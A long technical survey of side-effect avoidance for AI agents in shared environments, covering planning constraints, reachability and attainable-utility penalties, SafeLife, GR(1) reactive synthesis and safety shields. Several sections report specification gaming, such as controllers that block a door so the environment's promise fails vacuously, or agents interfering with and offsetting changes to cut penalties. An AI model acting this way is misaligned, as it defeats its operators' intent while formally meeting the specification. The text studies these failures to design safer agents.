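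Weld and Etzioni's explanation in words is better than their formula here. A sequence of actions satisfies the constraint, they write, "if none of the actions make C false". As long as only the agent acts, a plan that meets this description also satisfies the formula. With a second user, we need a version that compares the states on either side of each action:

if Cθ held at the start and holds immediately before the softbot's j-th action, it holds immediately after it

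Under this version, the softbot is responsible for the loss in B but not for the one in D. Yet B and C contain the same three actions, with only the last two in a different order, and the paper is lost in both. The rule makes whoever acted last responsible. That is a poor guide to responsibility if, say, the colleague erased the tape in C because the softbot had left no note that the tape held the only copy.

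The third failure concerns restore. Suppose data.txt is compressed at the start, and the colleague uncompresses it to work on it while the softbot is freeing disk space. The definition requires the softbot to undo this by compressing data.txt again by the time it finishes, because the file was compressed in W₀ and the goal of using less than 90% of the disk doesn't require it to be uncompressed.

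The planning procedure improves on the definition here because it derives cleanup goals only from the softbot's own actions. If only the colleague had uncompressed data.txt, the softbot would leave it alone. But if the softbot had uncompressed the file to search it and the colleague had then opened it, the softbot would still recompress it while the colleague was using it.

Weld and Etzioni anticipated part of this. They didn't want the agent to clean up after others, and chose the state at the time of the command as the reference point. They saw that an agent might start tidying while a human was still working, and suggested indexing each constraint by the agent it applies to. They left open what should happen in a world that isn't static. Indexing would settle history D, because the constraint would apply only to the softbot's actions and the colleague deleted notes.txt. It wouldn't settle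 the erased tape in B, because there the softbot itself breaks a constraint that applies to it. That problem follows from the definitions once a colleague can act.

Indexing also requires a record of who did what. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) provides a notation based on the situation calculus, in which do(i, a) is true at a given time if agent i performs action a at that time. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) addresses side effects of several agents acting at once, and divides a joint penalty among them. This helps when one supervising process controls all the agents, as in that paper, but is less useful for the softbot, which works alongside a human whom no such process controls. The 2024 model also assumes that no agent's actions affect another's progress, so it excludes a colleague who blocks or spoils the softbot's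 plan.

### Leaving other agents able to reach their goals

A dont-disturb constraint protects only what somebody has thought to list. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) consider what other agents can still do after the plan ends. A plan has a *goal side effect* on another agent if that agent could have reached a goal from the initial state but can't reach it from the final one. It has a *policy side effect* if the agent can no longer reach the goal by following its existing policy, even if it could reach it another way. Suppose the colleague may want to print paper.tex next week, and can read the tape. The colleague can still do so if the file is archived before it is deleted, but not if it is deleted without a copy, so a planner could tell the two plans apart without a constraint about tapes.

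Their main example is the Canadian wildlife domain. A robot truck has to cross a grid to a factory, and it leaks oil into every cell it touches. Animals can't enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, it blocks all three goals. But the truck can clean up to three cells, and a better plan cleans some along the way. The beaver can then reach the tree, though not the wood, and the raccoon can reach the fountain by a different path than it had planned. This plan has one goal side effect and two policy side effects.

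Klassen and colleagues find such plans by turning the task into a planning problem with penalties. Once the truck has reached the factory, the planner saves a copy of the state. It then tries to reach each animal's goals one at a time, going back to the saved copy before each attempt, and adds a penalty for every goal it gives up. The plan with the lowest total penalty is the one in which the truck leaves the most goals within reach. Some goals can be given more weight, for example because another agent is more likely to pursue them.

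They compared these plans with ordinary ones, and with plans that change as few facts as possible beyond those in the goal. In the floor-tile problems, robots paint tiles and can't stand on a painted one. In the storage problems, hoists move crates. The table gives the results for four problems, with planning times that leave out the time for setting up the problem:

| Problem | Ordinary plan | Plan with the fewest changes | Plan that preserves goals |
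|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 17 changes, 3 goals blocked, 0.5 s | 13 changes, 3 goals blocked, 20.2 s | 1 goal blocked, 38.0 s |
| Floor tiles A | 6 changes, none blocked, 0.5 s | 2 changes, 1 goal blocked, 16.9 s | none blocked, 56.4 s |
| Floor tiles C | 5 changes, 1 goal blocked, 0.5 s | 1 change, none blocked, 18.5 s | none blocked, 97.2 s |
| Storage C | 14 changes, 2 goals blocked, 0.4 s | 10 changes, none blocked, 7.0 s | none blocked, 16.2 s |

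In the Floor tiles A row, the plan with the fewest changes altered two facts instead of six, but it blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. A single painted tile can matter more to another robot than several changes elsewhere, so the number of changes is a poor measure of harm.

In seven of the ten distinct problems, the ordinary plan blocked none of the listed goals, so the goal-preserving planner had nothing to improve. Policy side effects were more common. The ordinary plans caused 40 across the ten problems, and plans designed to avoid them caused 11. Klassen and colleagues call the experiments a proof of concept and caution that the numbers depend heavily on the choice of problems.

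The other agents act only after the plan is finished. Klassen and colleagues compare them to roommates who share a kitchen and cook one after another, each leaving it usable for the next. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* explains that every action in the test problems has the precondition that it is the acting agent's turn. At the start it is only the truck's turn, so no animal can move while the truck is driving. Klassen and colleagues name simultaneous action as a limitation of their approach. They prove that the optimal plan blocks the fewest listed goals, or the lowest total weight of them, if no other agent acts until the plan is finished.

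If the animals move during the plan, the result no longer holds. The beaver may set off for the tree and find its way blocked by oil that the truck would have cleaned two steps later. The planner ignores this delay because it scores only the final state. The beaver may also block the truck, since the two can't pass through each other. On the shared computer, the planner would approve archiving and deleting paper.tex because the colleague could still print it from the tape, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the colleague might erase the tape halfway through the plan.

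Even if everybody waits, the planner can also miss conflicts between the other roommates' goals, because it tests each goal separately, starting from the same saved state. If the first roommate leaves one egg, either of the other two can still make an omelette, so the plan blocks neither goal, but only one of them will get to eat. Klassen and colleagues concede that they don't look ahead to sequences of goals.

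### When the model comes from data

All of this depends on a model that includes the relevant facts, such as oil on the ground or copies on a tape. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) warn in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, a position paper without experiments, that this will be harder to ensure when programs learn their models from data. In the past, the same person usually wrote the model and the goal, and had to think about the situation while doing so. With a learned model, the person who sets the goal may not know which fluents the model contains, or may misunderstand them. For example, they may not know how small an object has to be for the fluent "small" to apply. Untrained users may also expect the planner to fill in what they left out, as a person would.

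The model may also lack a fluent for the harm, in which case nobody can write a constraint against it, or it may wrongly predict that the harm is impossible. But a learned model with a large vocabulary may include side effects that the user never thought of, which the planner can then try to avoid. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise therefore want programs to learn more of an action's effects than a particular task requires. They also suggest monitoring a plan for side effects while the agent carries it out, as well as checking whether the plan can still reach the goal.

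A second user makes learning harder still. If the softbot learns from logs recorded at night, when nobody else is logged in, its model will contain no event that erases a tape, and archived files will seem permanently safe. If it learns during the day from logs of its own commands, it may record the colleague's erasures as an occasional effect of whatever command it was running at the time. If that command was usually *archive*, the planner would be right to treat the tape as unreliable, but a reviewer reading the model would look for a fault in the archiving program instead of talking to the colleague.

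## Side-effect penalties when the surroundings move by themselves

A softbot with dont-disturb constraints avoids only the harms described to it. Two decades later the same difficulty came up in *reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can subtract reward for broken vases, but a room holds too many other things to list. A reward for one task implicitly gives no weight to everything else, so the robot may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain.

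According to a footnote in the paper, this seems related to the frame problem. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) explain in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that the two are alike because listing everything an agent shouldn't affect would be as unmanageable as listing everything its actions don't affect. But neither list covers changes that somebody else makes, and those changes have caused much of the trouble with the proposed solution.

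### A penalty needs something to measure from

The proposal is to penalise change in general and let the task reward pay for the changes that the task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at step t as:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the current state deviates from a *baseline* state s′, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable β, a robot will break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward is large, but it will walk round a vase, because the detour costs little. They compare three baselines:

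- The *starting state* is the state in which the agent began. The softbot's restore constraints also used it.
- The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

If nothing moves except the agent, the starting state is the same as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues made the two differ by putting conveyor belts in gridworlds, which are small worlds made of squares. In the Sushi world, a belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent has to reach a goal square, and knocking the dish off the belt on the way makes it neither faster nor slower. In the Vase world, the belt carries a vase that will break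 at the end, and the agent earns its reward by taking the vase off. The agent should leave the sushi alone and keep the vase safe.

### Three baselines on a short belt

Their measure of deviation, *relative reachability*, counts the options that the agent has lost compared with the baseline:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

|S| is the number of states, and R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. If the shortest way takes N steps in a predictable world, a discount factor of 0.9 gives R = 0.9ᴺ. If there is no way, R is 0. The max(…, 0) means that new options don't cancel out lost ones.

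Take a belt with two cells and an end. An object starts in cell 1, moves to cell 2 after one step, and reaches the end after two. What happens there is final: the customer eats the sushi, or the vase breaks. In one step, the agent can lift the object from either cell onto a table, or put it back from the table into cell 1. Ignoring the agent's own position, there are four states:

| From | to cell 1 | to cell 2 | to the end | to the table |
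|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Cell 2 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Table | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 1 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With the starting state as the baseline, s′ is always cell 1. Once the customer has eaten, the penalty is (1 + 0.9 + 0 + 0.9)/4 = 0.70 at every step. If the dish is on the table instead, the penalty is (0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + 0)/4, or about 0.07. The agent's penalty is therefore about ten times as large for letting the customer eat as for taking the food away.

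With the inaction baseline, s′ is the end of the belt from the second step on, because the object would have got there by itself. A meal the customer has eaten now incurs no penalty. An object on the table incurs a penalty of (1 − 0.729)/4, again about 0.07, at every step it stays there. In the vase's case, this penalizes the agent for keeping the vase intact, and the agent can end the penalty by putting it back on the belt.

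The stepwise baseline penalizes each action once, but the comparison has to include the action's later effects. One step after the agent puts the vase back on the belt, the vase is still whole, so a direct comparison with leaving it on the table gives a penalty of only 0.025. By the time the vase breaks, the baseline includes the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use *inaction rollouts*. They predict what would follow from each of the two states if the agent did nothing more, and compare reachability along both predictions, giving later states less weight. If each step has 0.9 times the weight of the one before, the penalty is 0.55 for putting the vase back and 0.07 for taking it off the belt.

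With β = 1, the penalties over 20 steps add up as follows:

| Baseline | Leave the object on the belt | Take it off at once and keep it off | Take it off, then put it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 13.35 | 1.36 | 12.02 |
| Inaction | 0 | 1.38 | 0.16 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

For the sushi, the agent chooses between the first two columns, and only the starting-state baseline gives a lower penalty for taking the dish than for leaving it. Krakovna and colleagues call taking the dish *interference*. For the vase, the task reward makes the agent take it off the belt in any case, so the agent chooses between the last two columns, and only the inaction baseline gives a lower penalty for putting the vase back than for leaving it off. They call putting it back *offsetting*. The penalty depends only on how objects move, so taking the dish and rescuing the vase get the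 same penalty in every row.

### What the trained agents did

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 episodes on each world, repeated every experiment 20 times, and scaled the scores so that 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. With discounted relative reachability, the agents behaved as calculated. When the penalty was measured from the starting state, they took the sushi and scored 0, but did well with the vase. When it was measured from inaction, they left the sushi alone but put the vase back on the belt, again scoring 0. They did well on both with the stepwise baseline.

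Agents without any penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi and 0.98 on the vase, so a penalty with the wrong baseline was worse than none. The strength of the penalty doesn't explain this, because Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β for each combination and kept the best. They picked the best using a hidden score for what the designer really wanted, which somebody deploying a robot doesn't have.

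A penalty can keep the inaction baseline and avoid offsetting if R is 1 for any state the agent can still reach and 0 otherwise. Moving the vase to the table then adds no penalty, because the agent can always put it back. But such a penalty doesn't count any change the agent could undo, however long undoing it would take.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, found the same pattern with a different measure. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of additional reward functions and penalises any change in how well it could pursue them:

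Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the amount of reward i the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then does its best to collect that reward, and ∅ is doing nothing. The extra reward functions can be random. Breaking a machine reduces the agent's ability to do many things, so it changes the reward the agent can expect even for arbitrary goals. Five random reward functions were enough in the tests.

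They then changed one design choice at a time. In one test, a pallet moves towards a person and the agent should let it pass. Only the version with the starting-state baseline stopped the pallet. In another, the agent should rescue a vase from a belt. The version with the inaction baseline rescued the vase, then put it back on the belt. The standard version, which uses the stepwise baseline, passed both tests. Since two different measures of deviation fail in the same way with the same baselines, the baselines are probably at fault.

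Turner and colleagues also describe the assumption behind each baseline about what puts the world in good order. With the starting-state baseline, the assumption is that somebody has already arranged things well. With the inaction baseline, it is that processes set going at the start will arrange things well if the agent leaves them alone. With the stepwise baseline, it is that the processes that arrange things well keep adjusting to what the agent does. Turner and colleagues chose this last baseline partly to allow for the responses of people nearby.

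The starting-state baseline therefore builds the sole-cause assumption into the reward. Krakovna and colleagues write that this baseline works well where "the agent is the only source of change". When others also cause changes, the baseline gives the agent a motive to stop them, whereas a false sole-cause assumption in a planning proof leaves the agent unprepared for what they do.

### The open door and the proof

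Two years after favouring the stepwise baseline, Krakovna and colleagues recommended going back to the inaction baseline because of another example involving a door. An agent has to leave a house to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The stepwise baseline penalises the agent for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The inaction baseline compares the outcome with a world in which the agent never left home, so the broken vase still counts against the agent, and closing the door reduces the penalty.

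Closing the door is also a kind of offsetting, since the agent undoes a consequence of its own action. People want offsetting in the door case but not in the case of the rescued vase. The inaction baseline encourages it in both cases, and the stepwise baseline encourages it in neither. The starting-state baseline gets both cases right, because each vase is whole at the start, but it also makes the agent take the sushi.

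The 2020 method rewards the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. On its own, this reward would give the agent another reason to interfere, because a future task might need the food that a customer is about to eat. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate a second agent that starts from the same point and follows a *baseline policy*, such as doing nothing. The real agent gets credit for a future task only to the extent that the simulated one could have achieved it too. Once the customer in the simulation has eaten the food, tasks that need it no longer count.

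They also define interference exactly. There is an *interference incentive* if some policy earns more than the baseline policy when the task reward is removed and only the extra reward remains. They prove that no policy earns more in a deterministic world, where each action in a given state always has the same result. The proof holds no matter who changes the state, as long as the transition function predicts when and how.

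The proof doesn't cover random events. Suppose the customer flips a coin to decide whether to eat, and the simulated customer flips a separate one. In a quarter of runs, the real customer eats and the simulated one doesn't, so the agent loses reward even though it has done nothing. It could avoid most of that loss by taking the dish. The proof doesn't rule out offsetting either. In a deterministic world, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline, so on the short belt the agent can still gain reward by putting the vase back.

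### SafeLife: patterns that grow by themselves

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) designed the surroundings in *SafeLife 1.0* to be harder to predict than a conveyor-belt world, in which one object moves along one line. They used Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent walks around a 26 × 26 grid, adding and removing living cells. It earns points for building patterns in marked places or clearing away red ones. Green patterns don't affect its score, and the test is whether it destroys them anyway. Some levels also contain *spawners*, which create new yellow cells at random.

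With spawners there is no single state that "would have happened" without the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley therefore compare two distributions:

1. When the agent has finished after t steps, let the level run on and record the next 1,000 states.
2. Run a copy of the original level for t steps without the agent, and record the next 1,000 states of that too.
3. For each type of cell, work out how often it occupies each square in the two recordings.
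4. Calculate the *earth-mover distance*, the least amount of shifting that would turn one map of densities into the other.

A pattern that moves one square counts as a small change, and two different but equally dense patterns of yellow cells count as nearly the same. Chance alone still produces a side-effect score of about 0.1 for yellow cells, where 1 is the largest possible effect.

This measure was only for testing. In training, they used a crude penalty λ for each cell that differed from its starting state, partly because it needs no simulation of the level. The results for clearing red patterns on levels with spawners, averaged over 100 levels played ten times each, were:

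| Penalty λ | Share of task done | Steps taken | Green side effects | Yellow side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Without a penalty, the agent left the yellow regions alone, and its yellow side-effect score of 0.09 was no more than chance. With a mild penalty, it kept going for almost the full thousand steps, removing new yellow cells to bring the level back towards its starting state. In regions that contained only spawners, such agents preferred to destroy the spawners. At λ = 1.5, the agent did almost nothing and so caused little harm. The same kind of penalty worked tolerably well on levels without spawners, where nothing would change unless the agent acted. At λ = 1.0, green side effects there fell from 0.27 to 0.19, while the share of the task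 completed fell only from 0.76 to 0.70.

*Conservative Agency* tested attainable utility preservation only on toy grids. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied it to SafeLife, using a single additional reward function because learning to pursue many random ones on such a large grid would take far too much data. However, SafeLife 1.0 has no other agents, only spawners that produce live cells unpredictably and don't react to being watched.

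### What the colleague would have done

The 2018 experiments computed the inaction baseline from a perfect model of the gridworld, and SafeLife computed it from a copy of the level. Nobody can run a copy of an office, so there the baseline has to be a prediction of everything other people would have changed if the agent had done nothing. This prediction replaces the assumption that nobody else changes anything, and the quality of the penalty depends on how accurate it is.

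The inaction baseline is hardest to predict when people react to the agent. The sushi customer doesn't react, but suppose the colleague in the corridor carries parcels out by hand whenever the robot isn't working. The parcel then reaches the corridor in the baseline too, perhaps with the door propped open all afternoon. The baseline also depends on what "inaction" means. Krakovna and colleagues let the robot stand still, and mention another definition under which nobody ever switches it on. On a conveyor belt, both definitions give the same result. In a storeroom, the colleague may come over to see what is wrong if the robot is standing motionless in front of the shelves, but not if it is absent. An operator could switch the robot off on randomly chosen days and record what happens, which would at least give averages for one of the two definitions.

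The stepwise baseline needs less history because it includes everything that happened up to the last step, including people's earlier reactions. Turner and colleagues tested a version that learned its values by trial and error, without a model. It passed four of their five tests and failed the one in which the effect was delayed. Looking further ahead again requires a model of what everybody will do next.

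Doing nothing for one step isn't always harmless. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car on a winding road will crash if its driver stops steering, so a penalty measured against that crash doesn't discourage an agent from spilling coffee in the car. Wainwright and Eckersley note that such an agent may conclude that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive action. Following the road would be a better baseline, but someone has to specify a suitable baseline for every kind of task.

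With several agents, a side-effect penalty can miss harm even when each agent correctly predicts what would have happened without its own action. If two robots spill oil on the same tile at the same moment, the tile would still have been oily if either one had waited, so a stepwise penalty calculated separately for each robot is zero for both. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* studies robots that do no harm alone but cause side effects together, and concludes that methods designed for a single agent don't carry over.

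One alternative is to measure effects on other agents instead of change in the environment. *Be Considerate* (2021) adds to the agent's reward an estimate of how well others will be able to do in future, and can give some people or groups more weight. Klassen and colleagues' planners count other agents' blocked goals for a similar reason. Such an agent has a reason to leave the sushi alone, because the customer wants it. But the designer now needs a model of what people want as well as what they do.

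Recent work mostly keeps the comparison with a default but differs on who should choose the default. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines the stepwise baseline with an estimate of other agents' mental states. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures harm against a reference action that the designer specifies or takes from an existing policy. This suits medicine, where there is often a standard treatment to compare with. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which puts a price on agents' side effects, fixes the null action by contract so that an operator can't switch to a more favorable default after seeing the charge. The contract doesn't determine what other people would have done if the agent had taken the null action.

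*Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) proposes a way to learn that part. The model compares the events that follow an action with those that follow a reference choice. It gives positive values to events that the action makes more likely and negative values to those it makes less likely. A meal that the customer eats either way cancels out. The method varies only the first action, and the data must cover what comes later, including other people's reactions.

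Another option is to use no baseline. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests language-model agents on 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets, and checks the record of each agent's own actions against what the user authorised. Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs showed the failure the benchmark targets, and the violation rate rose to 38.8% on tasks with ambiguous instructions. Changes made by other people can't count against the agent, because they aren't in its record. For the same reason, such a check would pass a softbot that deletes paper.tex with the user's permission just after the colleague has erased the tape.

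## Controllers proved correct against an environment

*Reactive synthesis* needs only a list of what other people could do, whereas calculating a side-effect penalty requires predicting what they would have done. Reactive synthesis computes a controller, a program that chooses the robot's next move from everything observed so far, by solving a game between the robot and its *environment*, which may consist of colleagues, draughts or other robots. Chrpa and Karpas's robust plans also work whatever the environment does, but they fix the actions in advance, while a controller can respond to what has just happened.

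Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018), in *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions*, write σ_ag for a strategy of the agent, σ_env for a strategy of the environment, and π(σ_ag, σ_env) for the endless history that results when the two meet. A controller σ_ag is correct for a property φ if:

for every σ_env, π(σ_ag, σ_env) satisfies φ

The proof covers both a colleague who closes doors out of habit and one who watches the robot and tries to thwart it, because each follows such a strategy. Like the proofs about ConGolog programs, it still depends on completeness of causes.

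The property φ is usually a formula of *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators about the future to ordinary logic:

- X p: p is true at the next step.
- F p: p is true now or at some later step.
- G p: p is true now and at every later step.
- GF p: p is true again and again, without end.

For the storeroom, we can require that the robot never hits the door (G ¬collision) and that it eventually reaches the corridor (F corridor).

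### The door as a game

Suppose the robot already has the parcel in its gripper, so only the colleague can open or close the door. In each round, the colleague sets the door open or closed, then the robot sees the door and either waits or crosses. Crossing with the door closed causes a collision.

Let Force(P) be the set of states in which the robot has a move that leads to a state in P, whatever the colleague then does with the door. The basic algorithm starts from the goal and works backwards:

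Y₀ = {corridor}

Y₁ = Y₀ ∪ Force(Y₀) = {corridor, storeroom with open door}

Y₂ = Y₁ ∪ Force(Y₁) = Y₁

If the door is open, the robot crosses and arrives before the colleague's next move. If it is closed, crossing causes a collision and waiting lets the colleague keep it closed. The third line therefore adds nothing, and the calculation stops. Because the delivery starts with the door closed, the colleague can defeat every controller by leaving it shut, so no correct controller exists.

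Now suppose the colleague promises that the door will be open again and again. The requirement takes the form "environment assumption implies system guarantee":

GF open → (G ¬collision ∧ F corridor)

The algorithm now makes several passes. Each pass collects the largest set of states in which the robot has arrived, can force a move to a state from an earlier pass, or faces a closed door and can force a move to another state in the same set. The set never includes collisions.

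The first pass finds only the corridor. The second adds the storeroom with an open door, because the robot can cross. It also adds the storeroom with a closed door, because the robot can wait and the new state will be in the set whatever the colleague does next. The resulting controller waits while the door is closed and crosses when it is open. It can wait forever only if the colleague breaks the promise.

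This formula belongs to a fragment of temporal logic called *GR(1)*, short for generalised reactivity of rank 1. Each side of the implication may contain a condition on the initial state, rules for single steps (under G) and a list of conditions that must hold infinitely often (under GF). F corridor fits because a robot that has reached the corridor can stay there, which makes GF corridor true. According to *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024), the fragment became popular because many specifications naturally have this form and an efficient algorithm exists.

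For the full logic, the worst-case computing time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For GR(1), *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016) gives a time proportional to n × m × |Σ|², where n and m count the GF conditions on the two sides and |Σ| is the number of possible states. With one condition on each side and ten true-or-false variables, that is about a million steps. With thirty variables it is about 10¹⁸, so either the model must be small or the program must handle whole sets of states at once.

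A reviewer should also look at how long a turn lasts. If crossing takes two turns, the colleague can close the door on the robot halfway. A promise that the door will again and again stay open for two turns in a row doesn't help, because the robot can't tell in advance which openings will last. The colleague could keep that promise and still close the door every time the robot enters. The robot needs a promise about single steps instead:

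G (robot in doorway → X open)

Programs can help find the missing promise. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) describes a procedure that starts by assuming the environment makes each of its moves again and again if it keeps getting the chance. The procedure then drops these assumptions one at a time, as long as a controller still exists. For the door with one-turn crossings, it can drop "the colleague keeps closing the door" but has to keep "the colleague keeps opening it".

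### When the environment breaks its promise

An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so if the colleague goes on holiday and the door never opens again, the controller has met its specification whether or not the parcel arrives. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a flight control system proved correct for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. If 100 arrive, the system may stop serving planes altogether and still be correct.

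GR(1) synthesis is a little stricter, because the controller must keep its step-by-step rules at least until the environment breaks one of its own. The robot waiting for a colleague on holiday must therefore still not drive at the closed door. Ehlers and Topcu went further with controllers that tolerate up to k broken rules between two undisturbed periods, if those periods are long enough for the system to recover. Bloem and colleagues describe another method, in which the controller calls a human operator some steps before it might fail.

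These methods react to violations of rules about single steps, which a monitor can detect. Nobody can observe that GF open has failed, as Bloem and colleagues point out for conditions of this kind, because the door may still open later. If the door stayed shut, the robot would wait forever without raising an alarm. For a real storeroom, an engineer would do better to assume that the door opens at least once every ten minutes. This assumption is stronger and easier to violate, but the robot can detect a violation after ten minutes.

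### When the controller makes the promise impossible to keep

The robot itself can also make the first half of the implication false. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a football coach who promises to win if no player gets injured, and then injures one.

Suppose the storeroom door opens inwards, and the robot can push a heavy shelf against it that nobody can move afterwards. The door then never opens, GF open is false, and the robot has satisfied the implication without delivering anything. The algorithm even finds this solution first:

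| Pass | Without the shelf | With the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | corridor | corridor; door blocked; storeroom with closed door (robot blocks it) |
| 2 | storeroom with open door (robot crosses); storeroom with closed door (robot waits) | storeroom with open door (robot crosses) |

In the first pass, a state with a closed door qualifies if the robot can keep the door closed forever. With the shelf, the robot can do that from the start, so the controller blocks the door on its first move.

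Existing tools produce such controllers. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, describe a maze of three by two cells in which two robots must keep travelling between opposite corners through the same middle passage. The controller for one robot may assume that the other reaches its two corners again and again. The synthesis tool slugs returned a controller that parks its robot permanently in the passage or in one of the other robot's corners.

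They fix this by requiring the controller to be *non-conflicting*, which means that after every finite history the controller allows, the environment must still have some way to continue that keeps its promise. Linear temporal logic cannot express this requirement, because it concerns which continuations exist, not what happens in any one history. They therefore changed the algorithm so that a state in which the robot waits for the environment qualifies only if some sequence of moves leads from it towards the goal or the promised event. A state with a blocked door fails this test, so the algorithm returns the controller that waits and crosses. In the maze, it returns one that lets the other robot pass. The worst-case computing time still grows with the square of the number of states.

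The basic version of the new algorithm can still allow a robot to deliver its parcel and then block the door. Majumdar et al. close this gap by adding the assumption about the environment to the robot's goals. However, "non-conflicting" is a weak requirement. A robot that leaves the door free for one second in every hour would satisfy it, because the colleague could in principle open the door in that second.

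Aminof and colleagues put the blame on the assumption instead. They accept a formula ω as an environment assumption only if the environment can make it true whatever the agent does:

there is a σ_env such that, for every σ_ag, π(σ_ag, σ_env) satisfies ω

With the shelf in the room, GF open fails this test, since the colleague can't open a blocked door. The assumption in the maze fails it too. For the storeroom, we can repair the assumption by promising less:

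G ¬blocked → GF open

The colleague can keep this promise whatever the robot does. If the robot now blocks the door, the promise counts as kept because its condition no longer holds. The robot still has to deliver the parcel, so blocking the door loses the game, even with the ordinary algorithm. Aminof and colleagues prove the general result that, once an assumption passes their test, a controller that reaches the goal under the assumption exists exactly when one exists for the plain implication.

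Bloem and colleagues discuss an earlier version of the test and consider it rather strong. For a safety argument, the test seems the better of the two repairs, because people can only be held to promises they have the power to keep, and because the reviewer can read the repaired promise on the page. But whoever writes that promise has to think of the shelf, while Majumdar and colleagues' algorithm needs only a model in which the robot can move the shelf.

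Aminof et al. also treat an ordinary planning model as an environment assumption. The assumption is that the environment responds with the listed effects as long as the agent respects the preconditions. Read this way, the classical model of the storeroom includes the extreme assumption that the colleague never touches anything.

### Shields for agents that learn

Unlike synthesized controllers, agents trained by reinforcement learning are hard to prove anything about. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) leaves the learner as it is and computes a *shield*, a small controller that blocks unsafe actions. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. A proof about the shield then holds for any learner, including one that has just started training.

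Computing a shield requires a safety rule and an *abstraction*, a simplified finite model of how the surroundings can behave. The abstraction may leave out details and probabilities, but it must allow everything that can really happen. The program combines the rule and the abstraction into a game and computes the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can keep following the rule forever. The shield permits an action only if it leads to a state in the winning region.

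One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre a second flows out. With the valve open, between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in. After each switch, the valve has to keep its setting for at least three seconds. The shield doesn't let the learner open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the level could rise by 3 × 2 = 6 litres to 99 before the valve may close again. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, since three seconds without inflow could lower the level to 1 litre. The game has 602 states, and the program computed the shield in less than a second. Learners with the shield found the best policy considerably faster than those without it.

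In another experiment, a robot had to visit coloured areas on a 15 × 9 grid while an opponent circled the centre. The program took 0.6 seconds to compute a shield against crashes into walls or the opponent. Only the unshielded robots received penalties for crashing. But Alshiekh and colleagues computed the shield from a precise model of this grid, including the opponent's movements, so the experiment doesn't test a shield against an opponent that behaves unexpectedly.

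If the surroundings do something that the abstraction excludes, the construction counts the game as won from then on, since the shield only has to work where the abstraction is right. Alshiekh and colleagues call the resulting state a "paradise state". Every action from it leads to a paradise state again, so the shield permits everything. This is reasonable as a mathematical definition, but an engineer would want the shield to become more cautious when its model has proved wrong. An error in the model can also do harm before anyone detects it. If a faulty valve lets in 4 litres a second, opening it at level 93 can bring the tank to 105 litres, although the shield approved the action.

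### Shields with the wrong model

Recent work mostly tries to correct the abstraction while the agent is running. The shields in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) keep a record of observations, estimates of unknown quantities, and a safety budget that they use up over time. Such a shield could estimate how fast water flows into the tank but couldn't add a missing second inlet to its model, because only the numbers in the proof can change.

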